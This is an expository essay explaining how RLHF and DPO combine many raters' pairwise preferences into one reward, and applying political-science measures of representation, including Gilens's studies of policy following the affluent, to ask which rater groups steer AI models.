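# Whose preferences steer AI models trained on pooled human feedback

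## How ratings become model behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A developer shows raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowd workers) two or more answers to the same request, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in early 2022 and ChatGPT later that year, and other developers of chat models soon adopted the method. A single model may draw on the choices of thousands of raters, who do not all like the same answers. Training combines those choices into one signal, and some groups of raters may influence the finished model much more than others.

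RLHF comes late in the making of a model. Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At that point the model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Asked at this stage to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It includes imitation of good example answers, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Ratings matter most for tone, format and other matters of judgment that no program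 can check.

### From a choice to a score

The following comparison is built on a pair of replies that Lambert uses to illustrate style. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking, and the model produces two replies. Answer A warmly calls the stress a normal reaction, suggests one quick practice run and tells the user to rest. Answer B briskly tells the user that they'll be fine and should go through the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A rater reads both and picks A.

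On many rating forms, raters also mark how strongly they prefer the winning response, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers have often discarded that detail before training and kept only which response won, so a rater who finds response A slightly better and a rater who finds response B intolerable produce the same record.

In the standard method the developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the usual construction. OpenAI's researchers took a copy of the language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into predictions of the next token, and trained it to put out a single number instead. That number is the reward, a score for one answer to one prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry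 model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a rater picks A. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a reward gap of 1 in A's favor, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.31, while a rater who picks B adds 1.31 and changes the scores more. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the effects of the two groups on the scores cancel out when the gap equals the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1, so the reward gap for a single pair reflects how the raters split.

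A rater who supplies a thousand comparisons is counted a thousand times, because the loss adds up comparisons rather than people. Raters' preferences also affect the scores of answers that nobody rated, which the reward model has to score too. OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT covered about 33,000 prompts, a tiny sample of what users ask. If a rater prefers a warm reply to a brisk one for a nervous speaker, that choice can therefore raise the scores of warm replies to many other people.

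### From the score to the model

The developer next trains the language model further, using the reward model's scores in place of human ratings. The developer supplies a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the language model writes answers, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

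If the score were the only target, the model would drift toward text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited number of choices. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had at the start of this stage. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Training aims to maximize

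average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

where β is the strength of the penalty, a number that the developer sets. This problem has an exact solution. Lambert derives it by rewriting the whole expression as a distance between the model and one particular set of probabilities; the distance is smallest when the two coincide. That set is

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

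where Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Much depends on β. For example, suppose A and B are the only possible replies to the nervous speaker, and 73 of 100 raters chose A, so A's reward is 1 higher than B's.

| Penalty strength β | Final probability of A, if A and B start equally likely | Final probability of A, if B starts ten times likelier |
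|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 14% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 42% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the starting model gives both replies equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives the warm reply exactly as often as raters chose it. With β at 0.1, it almost never gives the brisk reply, although 27 in 100 raters preferred it. A strong penalty (a high β) preserves the starting model's tendencies, which come from the text and example answers used in earlier training, not from these raters. Real training only approximates the exact solution, and real prompts have countless possible answers, but the direction of the effect is the same.

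*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the limiting case in which there is no penalty and the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, however narrow its lead. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Those training runs mostly reward solutions that a program can check, so the practice has less bearing on ratings than it might seem.

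Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. This leaves a formula for the rater's choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so the developer can train on the comparisons directly. Each comparison pushes up the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest when the model has the pair in the wrong order. Lambert names Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. He reports that reinforcement learning does slightly better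 when the two methods are compared directly, but takes more effort. Switching to DPO makes little difference to whose preferences count, because it keeps both the Bradley-Terry formula and the common pool of comparisons.

People no longer supply all of those comparisons. According to Lambert, one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment by another AI model costs less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for DPO now consist of AI judgments, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how those companies divide the work between people and AI. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card also describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution,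 a set of written principles. Raters share control of such a model with whoever writes the principles, but Anthropic does not say how much influence each has.

### One reward function for everyone

The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one score, which is the same for every rater. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that the standard objective fits a single reward to the pooled choices of many raters and drops the index that marks which rater made which choice. Two very different groups of raters can therefore produce the same scores. In one group of 100, each rater would pick a warm reply over a brisk one 73 times out of 100. In the other, 73 raters always pick the warm reply and 27 never do. Both groups produce a gap of 1 between the two replies' scores. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons between pairs of answers alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences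 behind them; raters would have to rank three or more answers at a time.

Pooling makes sense if disagreement is mostly error. One rater misreads an answer, another clicks the wrong button, and the average is closer to the truth than either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the procedure assumes aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds that the usual formula treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. The assumption is still the norm. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (October 2026) describes most RLHF methods as treating disagreement among raters as noise.

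Early evidence suggested that error did not explain all disagreement between raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of the method to language models, reported "significant disagreement" even between raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous text, differing interpretations and differing values as other sources of disagreement.

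Raj measured some of what pooling loses, using PRISM, a public dataset that keeps an identifier for each of its 1,500 participants from 75 countries. A reward model trained on the pooled choices picked the preferred answer in 64 percent of comparisons by people whose ratings it had not seen, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the errors surely arise because individuals are inconsistent in their own choices. PRISM participants also scored answers from 0 to 100, and some squeezed their scores together, some spread them out, and some started from a higher baseline. Correcting for these differences rater by rater cut the error in predicting scores by 8.6 percent compared with a single correction for everyone.

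Group membership was a poor predictor of how an individual rater used the scale. Of six traits, including age, region, education and politics, only gender had a detectable relation to these corrections, and it accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in raters' baselines. But this result concerns how people use a scale, and two groups could use it in the same way and still want different answers.

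How much the loss of raters' identities matters depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment, in which case a rater who departs from the instructions has made a mistake. They may provide evidence about some fact, moral or otherwise, in which case pooling their ratings works much like pooling repeated measurements. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the wider population. On that last view, the 27 raters who wanted the brisk reply were not wrong, and outvoting them is a decision that someone should be able to defend.

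Political scientists also ask whose preferences shape policy, and their dispute over whether policy follows the affluent has produced careful ways to distinguish a group that changes an outcome from one that merely likes it. The resemblance between rating and voting is partly mathematical. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites work linking the standard method to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. But raters are hired by companies, may not represent the public, and hold nobody to account. Together they judge thousands of small items, though each person sees only a few. Their choices produce a scoring rule rather than an elected winner, and that rule is then applied to answers none of them has read.

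## What it means for a group to have influence

A group of raters can supply much of a model's training data, approve of most of the model's behavior, or have the power to change that behavior, and none of these guarantees the others. Political scientists have spent decades distinguishing such quantities for voters and governments. Five of them also apply to models: a group's share of the data, its match with the outcome, responsiveness, the intercept and counterfactual influence.

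### Share and match

A group's share is the fraction of the training data that its members supply. It is better to measure this in comparisons than in people, because the model is trained on comparisons. A single figure for the whole dataset can still mislead. Dai and Fleisig note that only a small subset of raters sees each answer, with no guarantee about which ones. Older people might make up a fifth of a pool of raters but see almost none of the questions about pensions.

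Match is how closely an outcome agrees with what a group wants, whatever the cause. Political scientists usually call it congruence. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, scores a legislator's vote on a bill as 1 if most constituents wanted that vote and 0 if they didn't, and defines congruence as the average score. For a model, a researcher could list a hundred behaviors, such as taking a warm tone with an anxious user or declining to joke about religion, and count how often the model does what most of the group prefers. Scoring by majorities hides some dissatisfaction. If 80 percent of one group and 51 percent of another like the model's answer, both groups score 1, although nearly half of the second group dislike the answer.

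### Responsiveness and the intercept

To measure match, researchers must put wishes and outcomes on the same scale, and often they can't. Early studies used correlations instead. Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013), in *Representation*, describe the best-known example, in which Miller and Stokes (1963) compared the votes of 116 members of Congress with the attitudes of samples of their constituents. A strong correlation there could not rule out a Congress that was, as a whole, far more conservative or more liberal than the public. In the late 1970s Christopher Achen proposed describing the relationship with a regression line:

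Policy = a + b × Preferences + error

The observations may be districts, years or proposed laws. For proposed laws, Policy is 1 if the government adopted the law and 0 if not, and Preferences is the fraction of the public in favor. The slope b is responsiveness, or how much the chance of adoption rises as support rises. If b is 0.5, a law with 70 percent support is 10 percentage points more likely to pass than one with 50 percent. The intercept a is the part of the chance that does not vary with support. The error term covers everything else that affects adoption.

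Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, disputes the best-known findings about affluence and policy but uses the same equation. Enns reads a positive intercept as more policy than the public prefers and a negative one as less. That reading is safest when policy and preferences share a scale, such as dollars of spending, and the slope is close to 1. Subtracting preferences from both sides shows why:

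Policy − Preferences = a + (b − 1) × Preferences + error

The gap is zero at every level of preference only if a is 0, b is 1 and there is no error. If b were 1 and a were $2 billion, the government would match every change in the spending the public wants but would always spend $2 billion too much.

The version for a model is

Chance of a behavior = a + b × fraction of the group that favors it + error

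Here each observation is one behavior. The researcher measures how often the model does it and asks members of the group whether they want it. If the intercept a is 0.2 and the slope b is 0.6, a behavior that nobody in the group wants appears in 20 percent of replies, and a behavior that everyone wants appears in 80 percent. Part of the intercept may come from tendencies the language model had before anyone rated its answers, and part from rules the developer wrote. If a model refuses every request for a drug dose because of such a rule, raters' opinions about refusing don't affect how often it refuses.

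High responsiveness does not imply a good match. Matsusaka gives the example of a minimum wage of $11 when citizens want $10, but then change their minds and want $11. If the government does nothing, the wage now matches their wishes exactly, even though the government's responsiveness is zero. If it raises the wage to $12, it has responded perfectly but the wage is still a dollar off.

Matsusaka also checked whether the two measures are related in practice, using 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum. The referendum results show what each district thought of the same law its legislator had voted on. About two-thirds of the votes matched the district's majority. When Matsusaka calculated both measures for each law in each chamber, responsiveness accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in match. Some of the responsiveness slopes are based on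 a few dozen votes, so noise probably explains part of the weak relationship.

But larger groups of votes show the same problem. On laws that voters upheld, 80 percent of legislators' votes matched their districts, compared with 49 percent on laws that voters repealed. Yet responsiveness was higher on the repealed laws, where each extra point of support in a district was associated with a 3.2-point higher chance of a yes vote, compared with 2.7 points on the upheld laws. The intercept helps explain this. Legislatures had passed all 33 laws, including the unpopular ones, so many legislators voted yes against their districts' wishes, even though legislators from more supportive districts were more likely to vote yes. Similarly, a model whose developer makes it cautious about everything could be least cautious where a group most wants frankness and still be too cautious for that group nearly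 every time.

### Counterfactual influence

A regression of outcomes on a group's preferences can have a steep slope even when the preferences have no effect on the outcomes. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine that Jones prays for rain on exactly the mornings when he sees it forecast in the newspaper. Rain usually follows his prayers, so a regression of rain on prayer would find a strong relationship. But Jones has no power over the weather, because the chance of rain on any given day would be the same whether or not he prayed.

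A group's counterfactual influence is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome that would have followed if only the group's preferences, or its place in the data, had been different. Everything else is held fixed because other groups' preferences can change at the same time. For example, a political scandal that turned one group of raters against jokes about politicians would probably turn other raters against them too. If the model then stopped telling such jokes, it would be a mistake to credit the change to one group alone.

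Removing a group from the data can have a different effect from reversing its preferences. Suppose 30 of 100 raters agree with the other 70 that answer A is better than answer B. If the developer removes the 30, A still wins every comparison. If the 30 switch to B, A's support drops from 100 percent to 70. Removal measures the effect of the group's presence given its current preferences, while reversal measures the effect the group could have if it disagreed.

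### Three test cases

Suppose everyone who rates answers lives in one country, and people in a neighboring country happen to want the same thing as the raters on each of a hundred behaviors. The trained model does what the raters want, so it also does whatever the neighbors favor and avoids whatever they oppose. This gives the neighbors a match of 100 percent and a perfect slope. But their influence through ratings is zero, because if they changed their minds and the developer trained the model again on the same ratings, the model would be the same. Political scientists call this coincidental representation: a group gets what it wants because someone with influence wants it too, and only for as long as they agree.

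Suppose 10 of 100 raters form a group whose members always agree with one another. On 20 of the hundred behaviors, the other 90 raters split 45 to 45, so the group's votes decide which answer leads. On the remaining 80, the other raters favor one answer by too wide a margin for the group to change the winner, and the group agrees with them half the time. If the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, the group gets the answer it prefers on 60 behaviors. Its share is 10 percent, its match is 60 percent, and its choices determine 20 percent of the outcomes. If its agreements with the majority fall evenly across the behaviors it favors and those it opposes, the regression slope is 0.2. In this case responsiveness does measure influence, because the group's preferences are unrelated to everyone else's.

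A narrow lead has less effect on the model's replies when the penalty strength β is high. If two replies start equally likely and β is 1, the group can switch sides and lower the reply it used to favor from 55 percent of the model's replies to 45 percent. With β at 0.1, the same switch lowers it from 88 percent to 12 percent.

The group has this effect because its members agree while the other raters are evenly split, not because its ratings carry extra weight. Any ten of the 45 other raters who chose the winning answer could also have reversed the result by switching together. The influence of several overlapping groups can therefore add up to more than 100 percent, so influence is not a fixed quantity that groups divide among themselves.

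In the remaining case, a group has its proportional weight and loses every time. Ingham and Kolodny describe a jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, all with equal votes, which repeatedly holds a referendum on white supremacy. Every white voter votes yes and every black voter votes no, so the outcome never matches the black voters' preferences. Yet no voter on either side is decisive, because the result would be the same if any one of them had voted the other way.

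Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, denies that these voters have equal power. On this view, people who can expect many others to vote as they do have a "power of numbers" that makes them more powerful than people who can't, even if they have no control over those others. Ingham and Kolodny reply that this gets the counterfactual wrong. If one white voter had voted no, the other two million would still have voted yes, and that voter would have lost like any black voter. Concluding otherwise requires supposing that whatever changed this voter's mind also changed everyone else's, and the same reasoning would give Jones power over the rain. Their reply is persuasive about individuals, but they accept that the white majority as a group decides every referendum and the black minority decides none. Groups can therefore have very unequal influence even when all their members have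 equal influence as individuals.

Such a minority can fare better in training than in an election. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the minority's favorite replies appear in proportion to its numbers, as they did for the nervous speaker. Any rater who switches sides changes that proportion by the same amount, whichever group they leave. If β is much smaller, the penalty is weaker and those replies almost disappear, even though the minority's ratings have the same weight in the reward model.

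### Equal weight and equal success

As the persistent minority shows, a group that complains about whose preferences a model follows may be objecting that its ratings counted for less than other people's, or that the model seldom gives the answers the group wants. Equal weight would satisfy the first objection but might do nothing about the second. Enns and Wlezien, in *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation*, make the same distinction for voters, who expect their votes to count equally but also care what elected officials do.

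Asking who steers a model is asking about influence, but results also matter. The black voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example can object that the policy oppresses them, even if the votes were counted fairly. A poor match between outcomes and a group's preferences can also be a sign that something is wrong with the counting. Scudder and Grillos, a political theorist and an empirical political scientist, argue that outcomes consistently at odds with a minority's opinion should at least raise suspicion about the procedure. They also want to distinguish people whom decision-makers ignored from people who simply did not get their way. A low match score can't distinguish them, because both groups would have one.

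Some theories of democracy do not rest on responsiveness. Sabl (2015), in *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory*, found that empirical political scientists, especially those who study American politics, often treat responsiveness as a key sign of a good democracy and sometimes cite "democratic theory" in support. Political theorists almost universally reject that standard. In procedural theories, as Scudder and Grillos describe them, democracy depends on whether everyone had a fair opportunity to affect the decision. In deliberative theories, it depends on whether people exchanged reasons and listened to one another, and changes of mind are welcome. On either view, a government that carried out a majority's wish to strip a minority of political rights would be responsive but undemocratic.

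Sabl does not dismiss the measurements, and argues that theorists should worry more than they do about evidence that the typical voter's opinions have little independent effect on policy. For models, the disagreement means that a finding of unequal influence needs further argument before it counts as an injustice. Equal influence would not satisfy every theory either. Deliberative theorists ask for reasons, and a choice between two answers includes none, even if everyone's choices count equally.

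### Why models allow a better test

Whether a group steers a model is a causal question, and only counterfactual influence is causal by definition. With a model, researchers can in principle observe both outcomes the definition compares. They train once with all the ratings and again with one group's ratings deleted or reversed, keeping the starting model, prompts, answers and training settings the same, and then compare how the two models behave.

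The test requires several training runs with the group's ratings and several without them, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. Deleting a group's ratings also shrinks the dataset, so a fair comparison would delete the same number of ratings at random. Researchers also need records of who gave each rating, which pooled data often omit. The test measures only influence through ratings. People who never rated an answer may still have shaped the model through the text it learned from earlier. Researchers have nevertheless run experiments of this kind.

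Nobody can rerun twenty years of Congress with poor Americans wanting different laws, so political scientists have to infer influence from the laws that passed and the opinions people held. Enns points out that when two groups want much the same laws, it is impossible to tell from that record whether policymakers were responding to both groups or only one.

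## Studies finding that policy follows the affluent

One way around this problem is to look only at proposals on which rich and poor disagree. Martin Gilens's *Affluence and Influence* (2012) did this for two decades of American policy. He had already published the main result in a 2005 article, where he wrote that when income groups disagree, policy is "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens". Enns counts more than 8,250 academic titles that cite this line of work. The estimates remain the best-known evidence that a government can follow one group and ignore the rest, though other political scientists contest them.

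### Gilens's data and method

Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions that pollsters asked between 1981 and 2002. Respondents said whether they favored a specific change in national policy, such as raising the minimum wage or sending troops to Bosnia. Gilens checked whether the federal government made each proposed change within four years of the survey.

Pollsters recorded income in brackets that varied from survey to survey, so Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income for each question and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. He tested the curves on 451 questions that used identical brackets, and the estimates differed from actual support by about 2 percentage points on average. He calls people at the 90th percentile the affluent, though he puts their household income in 2010 at only about $135,000. He explains that ordinary surveys reach too few of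 the truly rich to measure their preferences.

For each income group he then estimated a separate equation:

log-odds of adoption = a + b × log-odds of support

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80 percent support means odds of 4 to 1. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted chance of adoption between 0 and 1. The regression is otherwise the same as before, and the slope b still measures responsiveness.

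Across all 1,779 proposals, the slope relating support to adoption was 0.31 for people at the 10th income percentile, 0.37 at the 50th and 0.49 at the 90th. When support among the poor rises from 20 to 80 percent, the predicted chance of adoption rises from 23 to 41 percent. The same increase among the affluent raises the predicted chance from 17 to 45 percent. Even among the 240 proposals that at least 80 percent of all respondents favored, the government adopted only 48 percent.

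### Proposals that divide rich and poor

On these figures, the poor have only somewhat less influence than the affluent. Gilens argued that the figures overstate the influence of the poor. Across the full set of proposals, support at the 10th income percentile has a correlation of 0.84 with support at the 90th, so coincidental representation would give the poor a positive slope even if policymakers listened only to the affluent. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), a post on the politics blog The Monkey Cage, Gilens reports that support differed little by income on about half the proposals. These include most questions about defense, the environment and the war on drugs, and even antipoverty policy, where both rich and poor favored work requirements and job training for people on welfare.

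He therefore sorted the proposals by preference gap, the difference between two groups' levels of support. If the slope for the poor came only from their agreement with the affluent, it should shrink as the gap widens, while the slope for the affluent should hold steady. He found almost exactly this pattern when he compared the affluent with the poor and with the middle class.

| Preference gap | Poor (10th) | Affluent (90th) | Middle (50th) | Affluent (90th) |
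|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 10 points | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Over 10 points | 0.02 | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |

The left pair of slopes sorts proposals by the gap in support between the 10th and 90th income percentiles, and the right pair by the gap between the 50th and 90th. The bottom row uses 723 proposals to compare the poor with the affluent and 322 to compare the middle class with the affluent. Among those 723 proposals, the odds of adoption are multiplied by about 3.6 when support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 percent, and by 1.06 when support among the poor rises by the same amount.

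Gilens looked for exceptions to this pattern. When people at the 70th percentile disagreed with the affluent, they had little more influence than the poor. Their slope was 0.16, which he could not distinguish from zero. The poor and the middle class also had little influence on the 192 proposals where they wanted nearly the same thing and the affluent wanted something else. The slopes there were 0.03 for the poor, 0.06 for the middle class and 0.54 for the affluent. When the middle class sided with the affluent against the poor, its slope was 0.42. These results fit coincidental representation, in which the middle class appears influential only when it agrees with the affluent.

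Gilens also considered whether the affluent seem more influential because they hold clearer opinions, since a group whose members answer at random will seem to have no influence. But his measures of preferences were about equally reliable at every income level, and neither the share of people with an opinion nor the strength of their opinions explained the difference. The association could also arise because politicians persuade the affluent. Gilens accepts that this explains some of it but argues that most comes from the public's influence on policy.

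He expects that if all incomes had counted equally, the United States would have had more progressive taxes, stricter regulation of corporations and a higher minimum wage. It would also have had less foreign aid, more trade protection, and more conservative policies on abortion and gay rights. So the affluent did not pull policy consistently to the right. On many of these issues, the majorities among rich and poor were on the same side and differed only in size.

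### Citizens, elites and interest groups together

Gilens's main comparisons estimate one group's slope at a time. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page put several possible influences on policy into one equation to compare four theories, in which policy follows the majority of citizens, economic elites, a broad range of interest groups, or mainly business groups. They used support at the 50th income percentile for average citizens and at the 90th for economic elites.

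For interest groups they used an index that Gilens had built for his book from the positions of 43 powerful groups and industries. The index is

ln(supporters + 1) − ln(opponents + 1)

where a group counts as one if the proposal touches its core concerns and as a half if it doesn't. The logarithm makes each additional group matter less than the one before. Six strong supporters and no opponents give a score of about 1.9, and twelve give about 2.6.

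Gilens and Page scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and corrected for estimated measurement error. Each measure predicted policy when entered alone, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for elites and 0.59 for interest groups. When all three were entered together, the coefficients were 0.76 for elites, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Gilens and Page split the interest groups, the coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups.

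In a joint equation, each coefficient describes how policy changes when one group's support changes and the other groups' support stays fixed. That is closer to counterfactual influence than a slope estimated separately for each group. But the equation can isolate the influence of average citizens only through cases where their support differs from that of the affluent, and according to Enns the two groups' support has a correlation of 0.94.

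### Congress

Larry Bartels reached a similar conclusion by comparing how liberally or conservatively US senators voted in the three Congresses from 1989 to early 1995 with the opinions of people in their states. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review by Elkjær and Klitgaard, reports that he found senators responded most to their affluent constituents, less to the middle class and not at all to the poor. Democrats gave the middle class relatively more weight than Republicans did, but senators from both parties responded most to the affluent.

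Bartels's results for the House of Representatives were weaker, and Enns notes that Bartels could not rule out that members responded equally to constituents of all incomes. Rhodes and Schaffner later found that House Republicans responded to the rich and House Democrats to the poor. After studying the Senate, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer suggested that such differences arise because senators follow their own party's voters, and Republican voters are richer on average. But Maks-Solomon and Rigby found that even within a party, senators responded more to the richer voters.

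Contrary to what most people would expect, Gilens found that policy was less responsive to every income group, including the poor, when Democrats controlled the federal government. Responsiveness was also more unequal. Gilens attributes this largely to the parties' core commitments, such as popular tax cuts under Republicans. Laws that clearly redistributed money to the poor, such as minimum wage increases, were still more likely to pass under Democrats.

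### Europe, and men and women

Studies of Europe suggest that the United States is not an unusual case, despite its expensive elections, weak unions and low turnout. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer in Germany and Schakel in the Netherlands closely reproduced Gilens's results, according to Elkjær and Klitgaard. Researchers who matched opinions to policies in Norway and Sweden also found that policy responded more to the affluent. Bartels and, separately, Peters and Ensink compared larger sets of rich democracies and found that social spending often moved against the preferences of the poor.

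The researchers who compiled the German, Dutch, Norwegian and Swedish datasets later pooled almost 2,000 proposals from the four countries. They focused on the middle class because majority rule would lead us to expect the poor to lose to the middle class, but it is harder to explain why the middle class would lose to the affluent. On proposals where the middle class and the affluent differed by at least 10 points, the slope was 0.54 for the affluent and slightly negative for the middle class, though the latter was not distinguishable from zero. These slopes come from a linear regression, so their sizes can't be compared with Gilens's.

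The researchers also found that, when middle-class support was held fixed, each additional 10 points of support among the affluent was associated with a 9-point higher chance that a proposal would be adopted within two years.

That advantage depended on which parties governed. In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden combined, it was about 13 points when left-wing parties held no cabinet seats and about 5 when they held all of them. In Sweden it nearly vanished under left-wing governments. In Norway, by contrast, the affluent had an advantage only when the left governed, although this reversal disappeared on economic and welfare questions. On those questions, left-wing governments before 1998 were about as responsive to poor and middle-income citizens as to the affluent, but after 1998 their responsiveness was similar to that of right-wing governments. Some of these comparisons involve few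 proposals and wide margins of error, so the change over time is the least certain finding.

Enns describes studies that apply the same preference-gap restriction to groups defined by sex or party instead of income. In a study of men and women, the researcher keeps the proposals that divide them and compares the two groups' slopes. The only information the design requires about a group is its support for each proposal, so it would be just as easy to apply to groups of raters and a list of model behaviors.

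### The systematic review

Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 25 studies from 2004 to 2020, with 1,163 estimates of how responsive policy is to particular income groups. Because the studies measured opinions and policies on different scales, the reviewers compared pairs of slopes from the same study instead of averaging the slopes. They called responsiveness roughly equal if the two slopes were within 15 percent of each other.

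| Result | Rich compared with poor | Rich compared with middle |
|---|---|---|
| Policy follows the rich more | about 65% | about 60% |
| Policy follows the other group more | 12% | about 10% |
| Roughly equal | 5% | 15% |
| Ambiguous | 18% | 14% |
| Number of comparisons | 308 | 232 |

The most common result, found in 32 percent of comparisons between rich and poor, was a positive slope for the rich and a negative one for the poor. Taken literally, the negative slope means that support from the poor makes a policy less likely. Elkjær and Klitgaard find this puzzling because the two groups mostly want the same things.

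Whether a study finds that policy follows the affluent depends largely on the choice of equation. After adjusting for other features of the studies, the reviewers estimated the probability of this result at 8 percent when each income group has its own equation and 59 percent when several groups share one. Researchers dispute whether the shared equation detects real influence or produces a statistical artifact.

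Still, in the tally, three-quarters of the slopes for high-income groups were positive and statistically significant, compared with half of those for middle-income groups and a third of those for the poor. But the 25 studies are not fully independent, since several reuse Gilens's design, and the reviewers saw signs that significant results were somewhat more likely to be published. All of the studies measured income. In *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, a summary for the WEALTHPOL research project on wealth and politics, Elkjær knew of no published study that compared people by wealth.

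### Why policy might follow the affluent

Gilens thinks money best explains why policy follows the affluent. Affluent Americans are more likely than others to vote, volunteer in campaigns and donate, but Gilens found that only donations follow the same uneven pattern as influence. Responsiveness to the affluent also rose over four decades as campaigns became more expensive. This evidence is circumstantial, and a household earning $135,000 is not a major donor. Page and Gilens suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires have much of the influence they detected. If so, most people at the 90th percentile get the policies they want because they happen to agree with the very rich.

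Donations also poorly explain why policy follows the affluent in Europe, where private money plays a much smaller part in campaigns. Elkjær and Klitgaard add that if money were the main cause, the rich should have their largest advantage on economic policy and on obscure, specific measures that few voters notice. Across the published studies, the rich had no statistically significant extra advantage in either area.

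Turnout is a weaker explanation for why policy follows the affluent. The poor vote less than the rich, but the middle class votes in large numbers, and Gilens estimates that it has no more influence than the poor when it disagrees with the affluent. Peters and Ensink estimated that responsiveness would be unequal only where turnout fell below 40 percent, which did not happen in any country they studied.

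The explanation based on who holds office fits more of the evidence. Few politicians anywhere have been poor, so they may misunderstand or overlook what poor people want. Several recent studies found that elected representatives judge the opinions of affluent citizens more accurately than those of poor ones. Yet Elkjær and Klitgaard point out that the educated middle class is well represented in most European parliaments, and policy appears to favor the affluent over them too.

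Lobbying affects policy, but it doesn't seem to create the gap between income groups. When Gilens added his interest-group index to the equation for the affluent, the slope for their preferences stayed at 0.49 across all proposals. Among the 322 proposals on which they and the middle class differed, it fell from 0.47 to 0.38, a statistically insignificant change. Business lobbies often opposed what the poor wanted without favoring what the affluent wanted. The positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, for example, correlated at −0.20 with the preferences of the poor and −0.03 with those of the affluent. Some lobbies helped the poor. On Social Security and Medicare, groups such as AARP, which represents older Americans, wanted much the same as people with low incomes, and policy was unusually responsive to the poor.

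Elkjær and Klitgaard see promise in a different explanation, based on the fact that richer people tend to know more about politics. Richer people may therefore adjust their opinions to circumstances, and favor more spending in a recession just as the government is about to spend more. Policy would then appear to follow them even if they had no special power. This could explain why the pattern looks so similar in countries with very different politics. It fits the European results on party less well, because the affluent would have to be adjusting their opinions to match some governments' plans and not others'.

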